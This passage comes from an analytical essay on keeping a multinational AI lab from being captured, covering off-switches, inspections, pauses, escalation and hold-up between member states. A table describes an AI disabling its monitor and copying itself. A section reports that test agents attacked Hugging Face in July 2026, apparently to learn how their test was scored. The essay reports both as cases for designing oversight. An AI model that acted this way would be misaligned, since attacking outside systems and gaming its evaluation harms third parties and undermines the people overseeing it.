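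A member might also want to disable a lab that nobody has captured. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a state that fears the peace it will have to accept later attacks a rival that is growing stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. The two could agree that the stronger state will show restraint, but the weaker state could not enforce the agreement. In Fearon's example, Russia before 1914 might have wanted to promise Austria moderation in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep the promise once its army had grown.

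The equivalent in a joint lab is a new model that would greatly strengthen the host. The other members may expect the host to use its position to demand worse terms for them without breaking the charter. If this pushes their expected *s* below *d*, they do better by disabling the lab before the model is ready. Better inspections would not help, because the members are not mistaken about anything.

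In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) calculates how large such a shift in power must be to cause a war. In his model, two patient states bargain repeatedly over a territory, and one is about to become stronger. If war would destroy a share *k* of the territory's value, the declining state attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *k*/(1 − *k*). With 10% destruction, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. With 30%, it takes about 43 points. If war would destroy half the value, no shift is large enough.

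Powell's result depends on how much power shifts in one step, because the state that is about to grow stronger can make up for a small shift with concessions now. If a single new model raised the host's chance of winning a struggle for the lab by 50 percentage points, the other members would have reason to act first, even with 30% destruction. They would not have that reason if the same gain came in two steps of 25 points, with time to renegotiate in between. This is a reason, independent of technical safety, to release capabilities slowly.

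The host could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that in the older European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too, so they would have less reason to attack it. Similarly, a joint lab could move chips and experienced staff to other members' sites before each major advance.

Small concessions can also cause trouble if they make the host stronger later. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon says it was reluctant partly because it could not trust him to stop there, and the refusal led to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. According to Powell, a series of such concessions need not end in war as long as each shifts the balance of power only slightly. The danger comes when one concession shifts it sharply, as giving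 up a mountain pass might. A host's request for sole control of one more computer hall may be trivial, or that hall may be the last one it needs to run an intelligence recursion alone.

The off-switch can create a similar jump, because a captor does much better if it disconnects the switch before anyone uses it. Members who expect this have a reason to use the switch early. Fearon shows that no peace can hold without outside enforcement if the advantage of striking first exceeds what the two sides together would lose by fighting. He doubts that this alone often causes wars, since even in July 1914 European leaders did not think that way. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle. Schelling worried that two sides who feared a surprise attack might frighten each other into one, but Powell has argued that rational opponents would not. The lesson for the lab is to build a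 switch that a first move cannot disable, so that neither side has a reason to rush.

A joint lab can use split keys and expiring licences, which are meant to make some promises physically difficult to break. Fearon and Powell assume that nothing can bind a government to a promise about the future, so the states in their models lack this option. Russia had nothing similar to offer Austria. How far these controls solve the commitment problem depends on how long it would take the host to defeat the hardware's protections.

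A member that disables the lab keeps anyone from capturing it but gains nothing else, whereas a state that wins a preventive war takes territory. Members therefore have less reason to disable the lab early than the states in Powell's model have to attack early, unless the members have another AI project ready to replace the lab.

### Sparing those who comply

A threat changes a member's behaviour only if the member believes that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will not. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that scholars of coercion between states have concentrated on how to make the first belief credible and neglected the second.

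The model can include this by adding a chance *q* that the others disable the lab even though the member considering seizure has followed the rules. Compliance is then worth (1 − *q*)*S* + *qD*, and the required *p* rises by *q*(*S* − *D*)/(*W* − *D*). With a prize of 30 and an even chance of a wrongful shutdown, *p* has to reach 79% instead of 57%. If a shutdown were certain either way, no threat would deter seizure. For a prize of 1,000, the same chance raises the requirement by less than one percentage point. Assurances therefore do most to restrain a member with moderate ambitions, or one considering seizing the lab mainly because it expects to lose it anyway, and hardly affect a government that wants to dominate the world.

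Kydd and McManus find in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017) that threats are useful in most negotiations because they help a state get a better deal. Assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them, because power is shifting or because the parties place too little value on outcomes between total victory and defeat. A joint lab could easily have both problems. Each new model may shift power between members, and a member may come to believe that it must either control the lab or be at the mercy of whoever does.

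Power makes threats more believable but assurances less so, according to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. A switch that each member can use alone makes a strong threat, but gives the host little reason to believe that good behaviour will protect it. Requiring a quorum weakens the threat somewhat but makes the assurance more believable, because no single government could stop the machines alone. The charter could also list the evidence that justifies a stop, require compensation for the host if the members were wrong, and set a fixed procedure for restarting the machines.

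States can also earn a reputation for leaving alone those who comply. This would be slow in a new lab. Patience in small disputes might also be a poor guide to how members would act if they suspected that someone had captured the lab, and they would get only one chance to show how they would act then.

The tension between power and assurance helps the members by making their threat to disable the lab easier to believe when a capture would be decisive. A captor would like to promise them such good treatment that they put *v* above *d* and leave the switch alone. But the more completely it would dominate them, the less they can rely on its promise. Members are most likely to give in to a captor that would be strong enough to rule the lab but weak enough to need their goodwill.

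### Constitutions and the possibility of revolt

The lab's charter resembles a national constitution, which also has to restrain the people who command the police. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that a democracy lasts only if its officials find it in their interest to respect the limits on their power. They will if citizens are ready to resist together when someone crosses those limits. Citizens find it hard to coordinate because a ruler can buy off one group while taking from another.

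In Weingast's model, a ruler faces two groups and can be removed only if both resist. Each group might be tempted to stay quiet while the ruler robs the other, but they can protect themselves if both resist whenever either is robbed. Each has a reason to help because it knows that if it doesn't, it will get no help later. Members of a joint lab could adopt the same principle and treat a breach of any member's rights as a breach of their own. If the host then offered three members cheap access to the models in return for their silence about a breach against another member, they would have reason to be alarmed.

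*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011) extends the idea to elections. In the 2006 draft, a ruler divides a fixed sum among many citizens each period, and the citizens can remove the ruler if enough of them protest, at some cost to themselves. If everyone values the next period at 90% of the present one, the ruler has to keep at least 10% of the sum, or else the ruler does better by taking everything and accepting removal. In each period, every citizen has to receive at least about 11% of the cost of protesting, or the old arrangement is not worth defending. Smaller members that got almost nothing from a joint lab could not be expected to take risks to save it.

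When each citizen sees only how the ruler has treated them and small protests go unnoticed, citizens cannot coordinate, and the ruler keeps everything. Regular elections solve this. If the ruler cancels one, every citizen sees it and knows that the others have seen it too, so they can all treat the cancellation as a signal to act. A joint lab could do the same by fixing dates for inspections, votes and the publication of its training records. If inspections were due on the first Monday of each month and the host turned inspectors away, all the members would know at once, without having to share secret intelligence.

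Elections also help when citizens can't tell whether bad results are the ruler's fault. With only the threat of revolt, they would sometimes have to revolt against an honest ruler to keep rulers honest. The lab's members face the same difficulty with a noisy alarm. In Fearon's model, citizens vote instead, and revolt only if a ruler who has lost refuses to leave. After a serious warning, the lab's members could likewise vote on whether the managers should step down, and use the switch only if the managers refused. Members would then be responding to a refusal that everyone could see instead of judging hidden intentions, although a captor would gain whatever time the vote took.

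The lab's members should find it easier to coordinate than a country's citizens do, because there are perhaps ten of them instead of millions, and each is a government with diplomats and its own sources of information. But the members also have to worry about each other. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) observe in *Self-Enforcing Federalism* that a federation must keep the central government from overwhelming its parts and the parts from undermining the whole. An off-switch that helps protect members from the lab can also increase the danger that members will undermine it.

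The comparison with constitutions fails when a capture becomes permanent. Fearon's ruler can take everything in one period, but the citizens can still remove the ruler at the end of it. Suppose instead that they succeed in removing the ruler only with probability *p*, and that a ruler who survives keeps everything permanently. With the future again valued at 90%, the ruler will leave the citizens at most 0.9*p* of the total. That limit is 90% if removal is certain to succeed, about 51% if *p* is 57%, and zero if removal is impossible. In Forethought's lab, the other investors could safely hold the 48% that does not belong to the United States only if they could stop a seizure at least 53% of the time. This assumes that benefits are divided in proportion to ownership and that a captor gains nothing beyond the lab's own output. If capturing the lab also gave the captor a decisive advantage,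 it would be worth far more, and *p* would have to be higher.

The threat of revolt often fails to protect a constitution. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) notes that most national constitutions last less than two decades. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* cites an estimate that the median country goes through violent political change about once every eight years. A country can recover and write a new constitution, but a lab's members may not get another chance.

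Jacobi and colleagues argue that a lasting constitution must give citizens clear signs of when to resist and must also lower the stakes of politics. Law & Liberty explains that people who feel threatened by a government often support action outside the constitution, so limits on what any government may do make everyone less likely to break the rules. The same applies to the lab's members. In the model, if limits on the lab cut the value of a capture from 1,000 to 100 and the harm to the others from 500 to 50, the switch would have to work 86% of the time instead of 98.5%, and members would wait until their suspicion reached 17% instead of 2% before using it. A better switch would help meet the reliability requirement, but it would not raise the level of suspicion at which members act.

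However, lowering the stakes conflicts with the aim of putting the lab far ahead of everyone else, because that lead makes the lab worth capturing. Members could keep the lead and accept that the lab would be more dangerous if captured, or narrow it and accept more pressure from competitors. They might avoid part of this choice if the lab could stay well ahead in research while no single site had enough compute, staff and usable weights to exploit the lead alone.

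## False alarms, fading ability and escalation

The first sign that someone had captured a joint AI lab would probably be small, such as a gap in the monitoring data. The other members would learn of it through electricity meters, computer logs, cameras and their own staff on the site. Almost everything they might notice also has a harmless explanation, and they would have to choose a response before knowing which explanation was right.

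### What members would see

| What members notice | Fault or routine event | Insider or outside saboteur | AI acting on its own | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data stop arriving | A failed update or a cut cable | Someone has blocked the feed | The system has disabled its monitor | The host is hiding a training run |
| Chips run a job that nobody listed | A mislabelled experiment | An employee has a private project | Agents have started work nobody assigned | Managers are training a secret model |
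| Very large files leave the site | A scheduled backup | A spy is stealing the weights | The system is copying itself | The captor is moving the weights |
| Guards turn inspectors away | A fire or a labour dispute | Police are searching for a bomb | Managers have sealed the site to contain a system | Soldiers hold the building |

The right response depends on the cause. If the lab's AI is acting on its own, the host state is probably the other members' best ally, because its police and grid operator are nearest. If the host has seized the lab, asking the host for help only gives it more time. If an outside saboteur is trying to hold the lab back, members would help the saboteur by switching the lab off.

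Saboteurs often try to make their work look like a fault. Stuxnet recorded normal readings and played them back to the operators while it changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges. Attackers can also plant evidence against someone else. In February 2018, hackers disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that imitated North Korean tools. About two weeks later, American officials were privately blaming Russia, but the United States charged nobody until October 2020, 32 months after the attack, when it indicted six Russian intelligence officers. Members of a lab could not wait that long for evidence fit for a court.

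### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 is a recent case of slow attribution. The company disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

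OpenAI, which ran the agents, therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise them as its own. Outsiders needed another five weeks to publish an account of the motive. OpenAI could examine its own records, which a foreign government could not do. If a joint lab's chips had run on weekly licences, its members would have had to decide at least once whether to renew them before knowing who was responsible.

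The case is weaker evidence about states, because both companies are American and neither had reason to fear that the other was about to dominate it. A government that did fear this would put its intelligence agencies to work at once and might find the answer sooner. It might also settle on the wrong suspect, because it would be looking for an enemy. We cannot judge from one incident which outcome is more likely.

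But the case shows that a large attack can happen without any person ordering it. Suppose agents in a joint lab broke into a member's government network in the same way. The member would see an attack coming from the host's territory, through the lab's own connections, and might conclude that the host had turned the lab against it. A government that asked only which state was responsible would probably reach the wrong answer, because no state had ordered the attack.

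### What shared staff and inspectors add

Spying from outside can reveal soldiers at the gate or a jump in electricity use, but rarely who is giving orders inside or what the chips are computing. Engineers from several members, working in the same control room, would see new accounts appear, colleagues lose access and unfamiliar jobs take over the machines.

Inspectors can also test a suspicion by asking to be let in. If someone attempts a capture in 1% of years, an alarm from the monitoring system described earlier is right 29% of the time. Suppose an innocent host admits inspectors within a day nine times out of ten, and a captor does so one time in ten. A refusal then raises the chance of a capture from 29% to 78%, while admission lowers it to about 4%. At 4%, a member that values a capture at −50 has reason to leave the lab alone. A member that values it at −500 has a threshold of 2%,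 so it would still need more reassurance.

Inspections have drawbacks, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, not seismological ones, about how much doubt a government could accept. There was also a risk that inspectors would spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

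Daley applies this to an imagined US-China agreement under which each side would declare its large training runs. A joint secretariat would compare chip-use records with chip inventories and ask for access when they did not match. He warns that trying to solve one verification problem can worsen another. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets, and AI better at spotting violations also lets inspectors infer things they were never meant to learn.

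A joint lab has less of this problem, since its members already own the technology that the inspectors would see. The inspectors would still learn where the guards stand and how the off-switch is wired, which a member planning a capture would want to know. Timing also favors a joint lab. Daley points out that a state expecting a lasting lead has little reason to give its rivals warning. Members of a joint lab, however, could agree on inspections before anyone knew who might be in a position to take it over.

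Shared staff are not a complete answer either, because a captor could detain them, win them over or show them false logs. As a simple precaution, each country's staff could send a report home every few hours by a route the host did not control. The host could still stop the reports, but the staff's home countries would then know that something might be wrong.

### How the power to disable could fade

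Members might be able to stop the lab easily in its first year and hardly at all in its fifth, partly because the lab's defences will improve. A capable model can search the lab's own software for weaknesses and help engineers repair them, including any that a member's hackers had been saving for an emergency. The lab could not deliberately leave those unrepaired without also exposing itself to thieves. Members' agencies might keep up if they could use the same models. But if the lab spent months testing its best model before sharing it, its defenders would have a better tool than any member's attackers.

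Training may also spread over more sites. Suppose a captor controls several data centres, any one of which could finish its project, and the others have an independent 90% chance of stopping each. Their chance of stopping every site is 73% with three sites, 59% with five and 53% with six. In the earlier model, deterring a captor from even the smallest prize took a 57% chance, so the threat would no longer deter a captor with six sites. This is a danger only when one captor holds all the sites, since dispersal across several member states helps the members. A reliable lock on every chip would also avoid the problem, because it would work the same way wherever the chips were.

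The hardest change to counter is that AI needs less compute as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. A cluster that size would fit in a small commercial data centre, where members might never notice it.

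How much this matters depends on what a captor needs. If a fixed level of ability is enough, such as the ability to automate AI research, the number of places to watch grows every year. If the captor needs to stay ahead of everyone else, it still needs the largest clusters, because its competitors benefit from better algorithms too. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on frontier data centres being too big and hot to bury easily. That is a good reason to expect the power to disable the largest projects to last for some years, but a poor reason to expect the same for smaller projects that are still dangerous.

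### Reasons to act early

A member that expects to lose its power to disable the lab may do better to use it while it still works. This is another form of the commitment problem, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think makes preventive war over AGI especially plausible. The payoffs used earlier give a rough measure of this pressure. A member gets 10 if the lab runs by its rules, 0 if someone disables it, and −50 or −500 if a capture succeeds. Suppose the member can certainly disable the lab today, but a captor may try to seize it later, when the switch works only part of the time. The table shows how likely a later attempt must be before disabling the lab today becomes the better choice.

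| Chance that the switch works later | If a capture is worth −50 | If a capture is worth −500 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 17% |
| 50% | 29% | 4% |
| 10% | 18% | 2% |

Nobody in this example has broken a rule or even aroused suspicion. As the switch weakens, a smaller fear of a future capture attempt is enough to justify the member acting now. That fear also becomes more reasonable, because a captor has less to lose by trying.

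The rate of decline sets a rough deadline. If the chance of stopping a capture starts at 90% and falls by ten percentage points a year, it drops below 57% after a little over three years. Governments have reasoned this way about nuclear plants. In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor before it started running, partly because a later attack could have spread radioactive material. In 2012 the Israeli defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" in which its nuclear sites would be too well protected for Israel to attack. A host state that knows others think this way has an incentive to hide its improvements until they are complete. If the others catch it, they will have even more reason to hurry.

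Supporters of MAIM would answer that agreements could slow the decline. If inspections and limits on defences halved the decline to five points a year, the same drop would take more than six and a half years. Members of a joint lab could go further than rivals, because they have a say in how the lab grows. Their charter could forbid any new site, stronger fortification or larger training run until an annual test had confirmed that the switch still worked. A nervous member could then refuse to approve the next expansion, a much milder act than disabling the lab.

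This seems a good answer to fortification and to the spread of sites, both of which take years and leave traces. It does little about algorithms, because an idea that cuts the cost of training tenfold may exist only in a few people's heads, and no inspector can confirm that it has stayed there. The lab could share such discoveries with all its members so that no captor would be the only one to have them, but this would put dangerous models within reach of more states. Some people would also oppose annual tests because they do not want the switch to stay effective. Frelinger and Mueller want AI systems to withstand disruption, which would in effect mean giving up the power to disable the lab, and a host could cite them to justify its defences.

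### After a strike

Suppose the members have decided that the capture is real and found that the captor has disconnected the switch. A cyberattack might stop the machines for days or weeks, which would give the other members that long to negotiate. The captor's engineers would then disconnect the damaged systems, restore the rest from backups and fix the weakness the attackers had used. Missiles would do more lasting damage, as the attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 did.

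The host could retaliate without using force by detaining the members' staff, seizing their investments and cutting them off from the lab's models. If it attacked in return, the lab's other sites would be obvious targets, since they are valuable and their governments took part in the attack. An attempt to rescue the lab could therefore end with most of it destroyed. Members would be wise to decide beforehand how to protect the remaining sites and the staff still inside the captured one.

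It is hard to predict whether retaliation will stay limited, and restraint in one round is weak evidence of restraint in the next. After the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, Iran gave warning before it fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within two days. But the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in early 2026, and this time Iran's retaliation reached commercial data centres in the Gulf.

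An attack on a data centre is also an attack on the territory of the state that hosts it. The members could add a charter clause in which each host consents to a strike if a quorum finds that the host has captured the lab. This might persuade other governments that the attackers had a legal case. But the host would probably announce that it had withdrawn its consent, and its air force would resist the strike.

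The danger varies greatly with the membership, and is greatest where members could plausibly carry out a strike. In Forethought's lab, the United States is the most likely captor, and the United Kingdom is the only other founder with nuclear weapons. Most of the founders depend on American military protection. It is hard to imagine any of them bombing a data centre in Virginia, so the threat of a strike would add almost nothing to their switch and their shares of the key. A lab like MAGIC could include the United States, China and Russia, which are strong enough to strike one another and could respond with nuclear weapons.

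A conflict could become nuclear without anyone planning it. A government that detects incoming missiles may not be able to tell whether they carry nuclear warheads. An attack on the lab's power supply might also disable radars or communications that the host's nuclear forces use, and the host could mistake this for the start of a larger attack.

Nuclear-armed members' fear of losing their arsenals could add to the pressure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the first country to achieve this would quickly become the only nuclear power and could dictate terms to everyone else. LawAI is unsure that he is right, and arsenals may prove quite resistant. Even so, a nuclear-armed member that believed him might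 accept great risks to stop a captor.

### Stokes's ranking and the escalation ladder

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers such attacks between rival states in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington. In one of his scenarios, China comes close to AGI before the United States does. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that American sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while missiles and bombs would be "the most dangerous" option.

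According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian account of the report, Stokes reasons that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal conduct short of war. Bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have not yet crossed. Dir.bg adds that Stokes does not analyze how China would probably respond to bombing. TechRadar's headline makes the report sound more warlike than its recommendation, an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene.

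CNAS also gives reasons for caution about any attack. AGI would not bring dominance by itself, because a state would have to turn it into wealth or military power, which might not always work. AGI may also arrive gradually and without being observed. A government might then attack too early, or attack a system that would never have given its rival much of an advantage.

Stokes ranks the options in much the same order as the MAIM escalation ladder, but supporters of MAIM also expect the lower steps to work as warnings that limit the conflict. They may be wrong about this even if he is right that bombs are more dangerous than malware. He thinks cyberattacks are fairly safe because they are common, but for the same reason the host may mistake one for everyday spying and miss the warning.

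Past cyberattacks give Stokes some support. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, though hackers whom American officials linked to Iran later attacked American banks and tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. But Iran was far weaker than the states it blamed. Nobody has used a cyberattack to try to ruin the most important project of a nuclear-armed great power, so any claim that this would be safe is a guess.

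Escalating step by step also takes time. If the members needed a week to carry out each step, assess it and wait for an answer, three steps below a missile strike would take three weeks. Against a captor that might finish in two, they would have to skip steps, and the careful order would be of little use. Arguing over who was responsible could add to the delay, as the nine days in July suggest.

The case for the escalation ladder is stronger in a joint lab than between rivals, because the lowest steps need not be attacks. A member can demand an inspection, call a vote or refuse to sign the next licence, and the charter can define in advance what each step means and what will follow. The host cannot reasonably call these steps acts of war when it has signed a treaty that provides for them. Once the members go beyond the charter's procedures, they are in much the same position as rival states.

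### Remote sites, warnings and pauses

Building data centres far from cities would limit deaths in a strike and help to keep the lab's power supply separate from that of hospitals and military bases. If a mistaken strike hit a desert site and caused few casualties, the host government might be able to resist calls for revenge. But the strike would still be on its soil, and the lab's multinational staff would have to live nearby. Lower casualties may also make a strike easier to order. Remote siting is worth its cost mainly because it protects against the worst outcomes, and it should not persuade anyone that striking is safe.

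The charter might require members to give three days' notice before disabling the lab, so that the host could let them in, produce its logs and explain itself. This is sensible if the members are worried about a policy or an unexplained training run. But in a real seizure, three days is ample time for the host to copy the weights and dismantle the switch, so the members would have to stop the machines before arguing about it.

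A reversible pause lets them do that. Large training runs already stop and restart often. When Meta trained Llama 3, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unplanned, and the run still spent over 90% of its time on useful training. Engineers save the model's state at intervals, so a stop loses only the idle time and any computation since the last save. The lab could also limit a pause to training and leave finished models running for members that rely on them.

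Because a pause does so little harm, a single member could safely have the power to order one. In the earlier example of a lab with ten members, each with a 2% yearly chance of a false alarm, members would order 0.2 mistaken pauses a year on average. If each pause lasted three days, the lab would lose about 14 hours a year. Even if each lasted nine days, the time it took to trace the Hugging Face attack, the lab would lose less than two days a year. To prevent abuse, the charter could allow each member one pause a year and require three members to agree to an extension.

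The pause has to end automatically unless enough members extend it, because otherwise it would amount to a shutdown. A patient captor could therefore behave well for nine days and then carry on, so inspectors must be inside the building while the machines are idle, watching the weights and the switch. If the host refuses to let them in, the members learn something important and can move on to a longer stop. The chips would need a lock that the captor could not lift, so a pause depends on the same hardware as the rest of the backstop.

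### The US-China incident channel

Direct communication can help clear up a false alarm if the message reaches the right people and they are willing to listen. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the crews had not received the notice. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

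The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements. The American statement uses "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement uses "AI incidents". Neither passage defines an incident. Wu's *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the Chinese statement gave few details.

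By mid-November the channel was still being developed. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two governments were creating a line to promptly notify each other of serious incidents involving their own models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described it as in development on 12 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. Neither government appears to have announced that the line is working.

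Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the United States and China need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. That fits what happened in 2023, when a telephone line existed but China would not use it. A more basic problem, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, is that AI companies do not give their governments the information such a line would carry. No American federal law specifically requires them to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal agency that tests AI has $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several agencies share the oversight and none specialises in AI safety.

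If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese company instead, the American government could not have explained the attack before 20 July, because OpenAI had not yet identified the agents as its own. A hotline would have let American officials say that they had not ordered the attack and were investigating it. That might have calmed the Chinese government for a few days, although a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing.

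The planned channel connects two governments that report on their own countries' models. Members of a joint lab would need a channel that connected all of them and covered their shared facility. The lab could send its logs and alarms to every member at the same time, so that no government had to rely on another's account. A captor could falsify those records, but would have to keep them consistent with the electricity meters, the network operators' data and the reports from each member's staff.

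## Extortion, investment and security inside the lab

The power to disable a joint lab has drawbacks even when nobody tries to capture the lab. A member could threaten a shutdown to win a larger share of the profits, or to block a decision that the others have lawfully made. Members who expect such threats may contribute less. Thieves may also be able to use any access to the lab that members keep for themselves.

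### A member with little to lose

In a hypothetical lab with ten members, nine each gain 10 a year from the lab, while the tenth, a small country with few AI companies, gains 1. The lab's chips run only while all ten keep signing the chips' licence, so any member can stop the lab by withholding its signature. If the tenth member demands a single payment of 1 before it will sign again, the other nine lose less by paying than by waiting a week, because each idle week costs them about 1.7 in total. The tenth member could hold out for a year before its losses equalled the payment it demanded.

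The tenth member might ask for much more. If all ten negotiated equally well, they might split the yearly total of 91 equally, at 9.1 each. The tenth member would then collect 8.1 a year from the others just for signing. The others could refuse to pay, since it would rather have 1 than nothing. But refusing is risky if the member has its own AI project that would profit from the lab's closure, or wants a reputation for stubbornness in later disputes.

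Side payments agreed in advance would give such a member more to lose. If the charter guaranteed every member at least 5 a year while the lab ran, the tenth member could hold out for a payment of 1 for only about ten weeks before its losses exceeded the payment. The others would still lose more in a week than the payment would cost them, so they would be tempted to give in. If they did, other members might try the same thing.

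A quorum helps more. If it takes three members to stop the lab, nine can run it without the tenth, so a member refusing alone has no leverage. It would need two accomplices, each risking 10 a year. The other seven would need only one more signature to run the lab, so they could break up the group by making one accomplice a better offer. This would be harder if the three shared a real interest, such as wanting the next data centre built in their region.

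Under Forethought's plan, eight of the nine founders would share 15% of the equity, an average of just under 2% each, yet the leaders of all nine would have access to the kill switches. A founder with so small a share might lose less from a shutdown than from a decision it disliked. If so, and if each founder could use the switches alone, ordinary business would in effect need unanimity, although the plan lets the United States settle it alone, partly for speed. A small founder might consider that a fair correction. It would also have more at stake than its share of the profits, since the draft treaty gives members the right to buy frontier chips.

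Members could discourage extortion by putting down deposits, which they would forfeit if a tribunal ruled a shutdown unjustified. But the deposits would also punish honest mistakes. In the earlier model, a member that valued a capture at −50 would disable the lab once it thought a capture was more than 17% likely. If a false alarm also cost it a deposit of 5, it would wait until the likelihood passed 23%.

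Threats are most likely when the lab has just become much more valuable. Hart (2009), in *Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, argues that a fixed agreement works well in normal times because there is nothing to argue about. But when a deal's value or cost turns out to be exceptional, one party demands better terms, and the quarrel makes both less cooperative afterwards. For a joint lab, this might happen when it develops a model that can automate AI research, which is also when members would most need to cooperate.

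### Why partners might invest less

Economists call this kind of demand hold-up. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their long-term contract cannot cover everything, and ten years later the mine may be entitled to deliver coal that leaves a lot of ash. It can then charge the plant a high price for cleaner coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive. The plant's owners can foresee this and may build between several mines instead, so the risk of hold-up can raise their transport costs even if no mine ever makes such a demand.

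Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, use a yacht to illustrate the problem. It would cost the chef 100 to learn a cuisine that one rich customer would value at 240 and nobody else would pay for. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer to agree before he can earn anything. An equal three-way split would give him only 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can do without this particular skipper, so he bargains only with the customer, receives 120 and learns the cuisine.

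In a joint lab, each member with a veto can claim part of the gains from another member's investment. Suppose one of ten members could spend 100 training a research team whose work would be worth 240 to the lab. Hart and Moore divide such gains by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Under this rule, the parties arrive in random order, and each receives the average, across all possible orders, of the value it adds on arrival. The team's work adds value only once the investor and enough other members to keep the lab running have arrived. If it takes *q* members to stop a lab of ten, the investor receives *q*/10 of the 240.

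| Members needed to stop the lab | Investor's share of 240 | Worth spending 100? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | No |
| 3 | 72 | No |
| 5 | 120 | Yes |
| 6 | 144 | Yes |

By this measure, a rule that makes a capture easy to stop also makes members less willing to invest. The figures assume that members band together to demand a share. If they competed to sign instead, the investor could keep nearly all of the 240 under every rule except the first.

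In Hart and Moore's model, parties invest too little no matter who controls the assets, and no more than one party should have a veto over any asset. When two parties have vetoes, neither can use the asset without the other's consent. Giving one of them sole control would encourage that party to invest without discouraging the other. If this result were applied directly to a joint lab, it would rule out an off-switch that each member could use alone.

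But the model is about investment in skills, and Hart and Moore point out that the result may fail for physical capital. If two people build something together and only one of them owns it, the owner keeps the proceeds when it is sold, so the other has no reason to contribute. A joint AI lab consists largely of chips, buildings and power plants, so the case against shared vetoes is weaker for the lab than in the model.

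Hart adds that hold-up need not discourage an investment that a contract can specify, because the parties can agree on compensation beforehand. By contrast, his mine manager has less reason to think of improvements once the power plant owns the mine and can demand part of the gain for approving them. A treaty can state how much money and how many chips each member will provide, and inspectors can count them, but it cannot easily make a member send its best researchers or share its companies' best ideas. The power to disable a joint lab would probably do most harm to these contributions of talent and ideas.

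The power to disable the lab could also encourage investment by protecting members from the host. Suppose a member can spend 100 on chips for a site in the host state and will get back 150 if the host obeys the charter. If it sees a 40% chance that the host will seize the site and leave it nothing, its expected return is only 90, and it will not invest. If an off-switch deterred the host enough to cut that chance to 20%, the expected return would rise to 120. The member would then invest as long as it expected to lose less than 20 to extortion by other members. When the host is powerful, the off-switch may well attract more investment than extortion among the members drives away.

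### When a painful breakdown helps

Hart and Moore's parties bargain once, but members of a lab would deal with each other for years. *Reputation And The Allocation Of Ownership* (Halonen-Akatwijuka, 2002) shows that repeated dealing can reverse the conclusion about shared control. The ownership arrangement that works worst in a single deal harms partners most if cooperation breaks down, which gives them a strong reason to avoid a breakdown, but it also gives them the most to gain from cheating. Joint ownership is best when investment is inelastic, meaning that partners would invest much the same whatever share they expected. An earlier version, *Reputation and allocation of ownership* (Halonen, 1995), also finds that a "hostage type solution" can arise, and that ownership may stop mattering if the partners are very patient.

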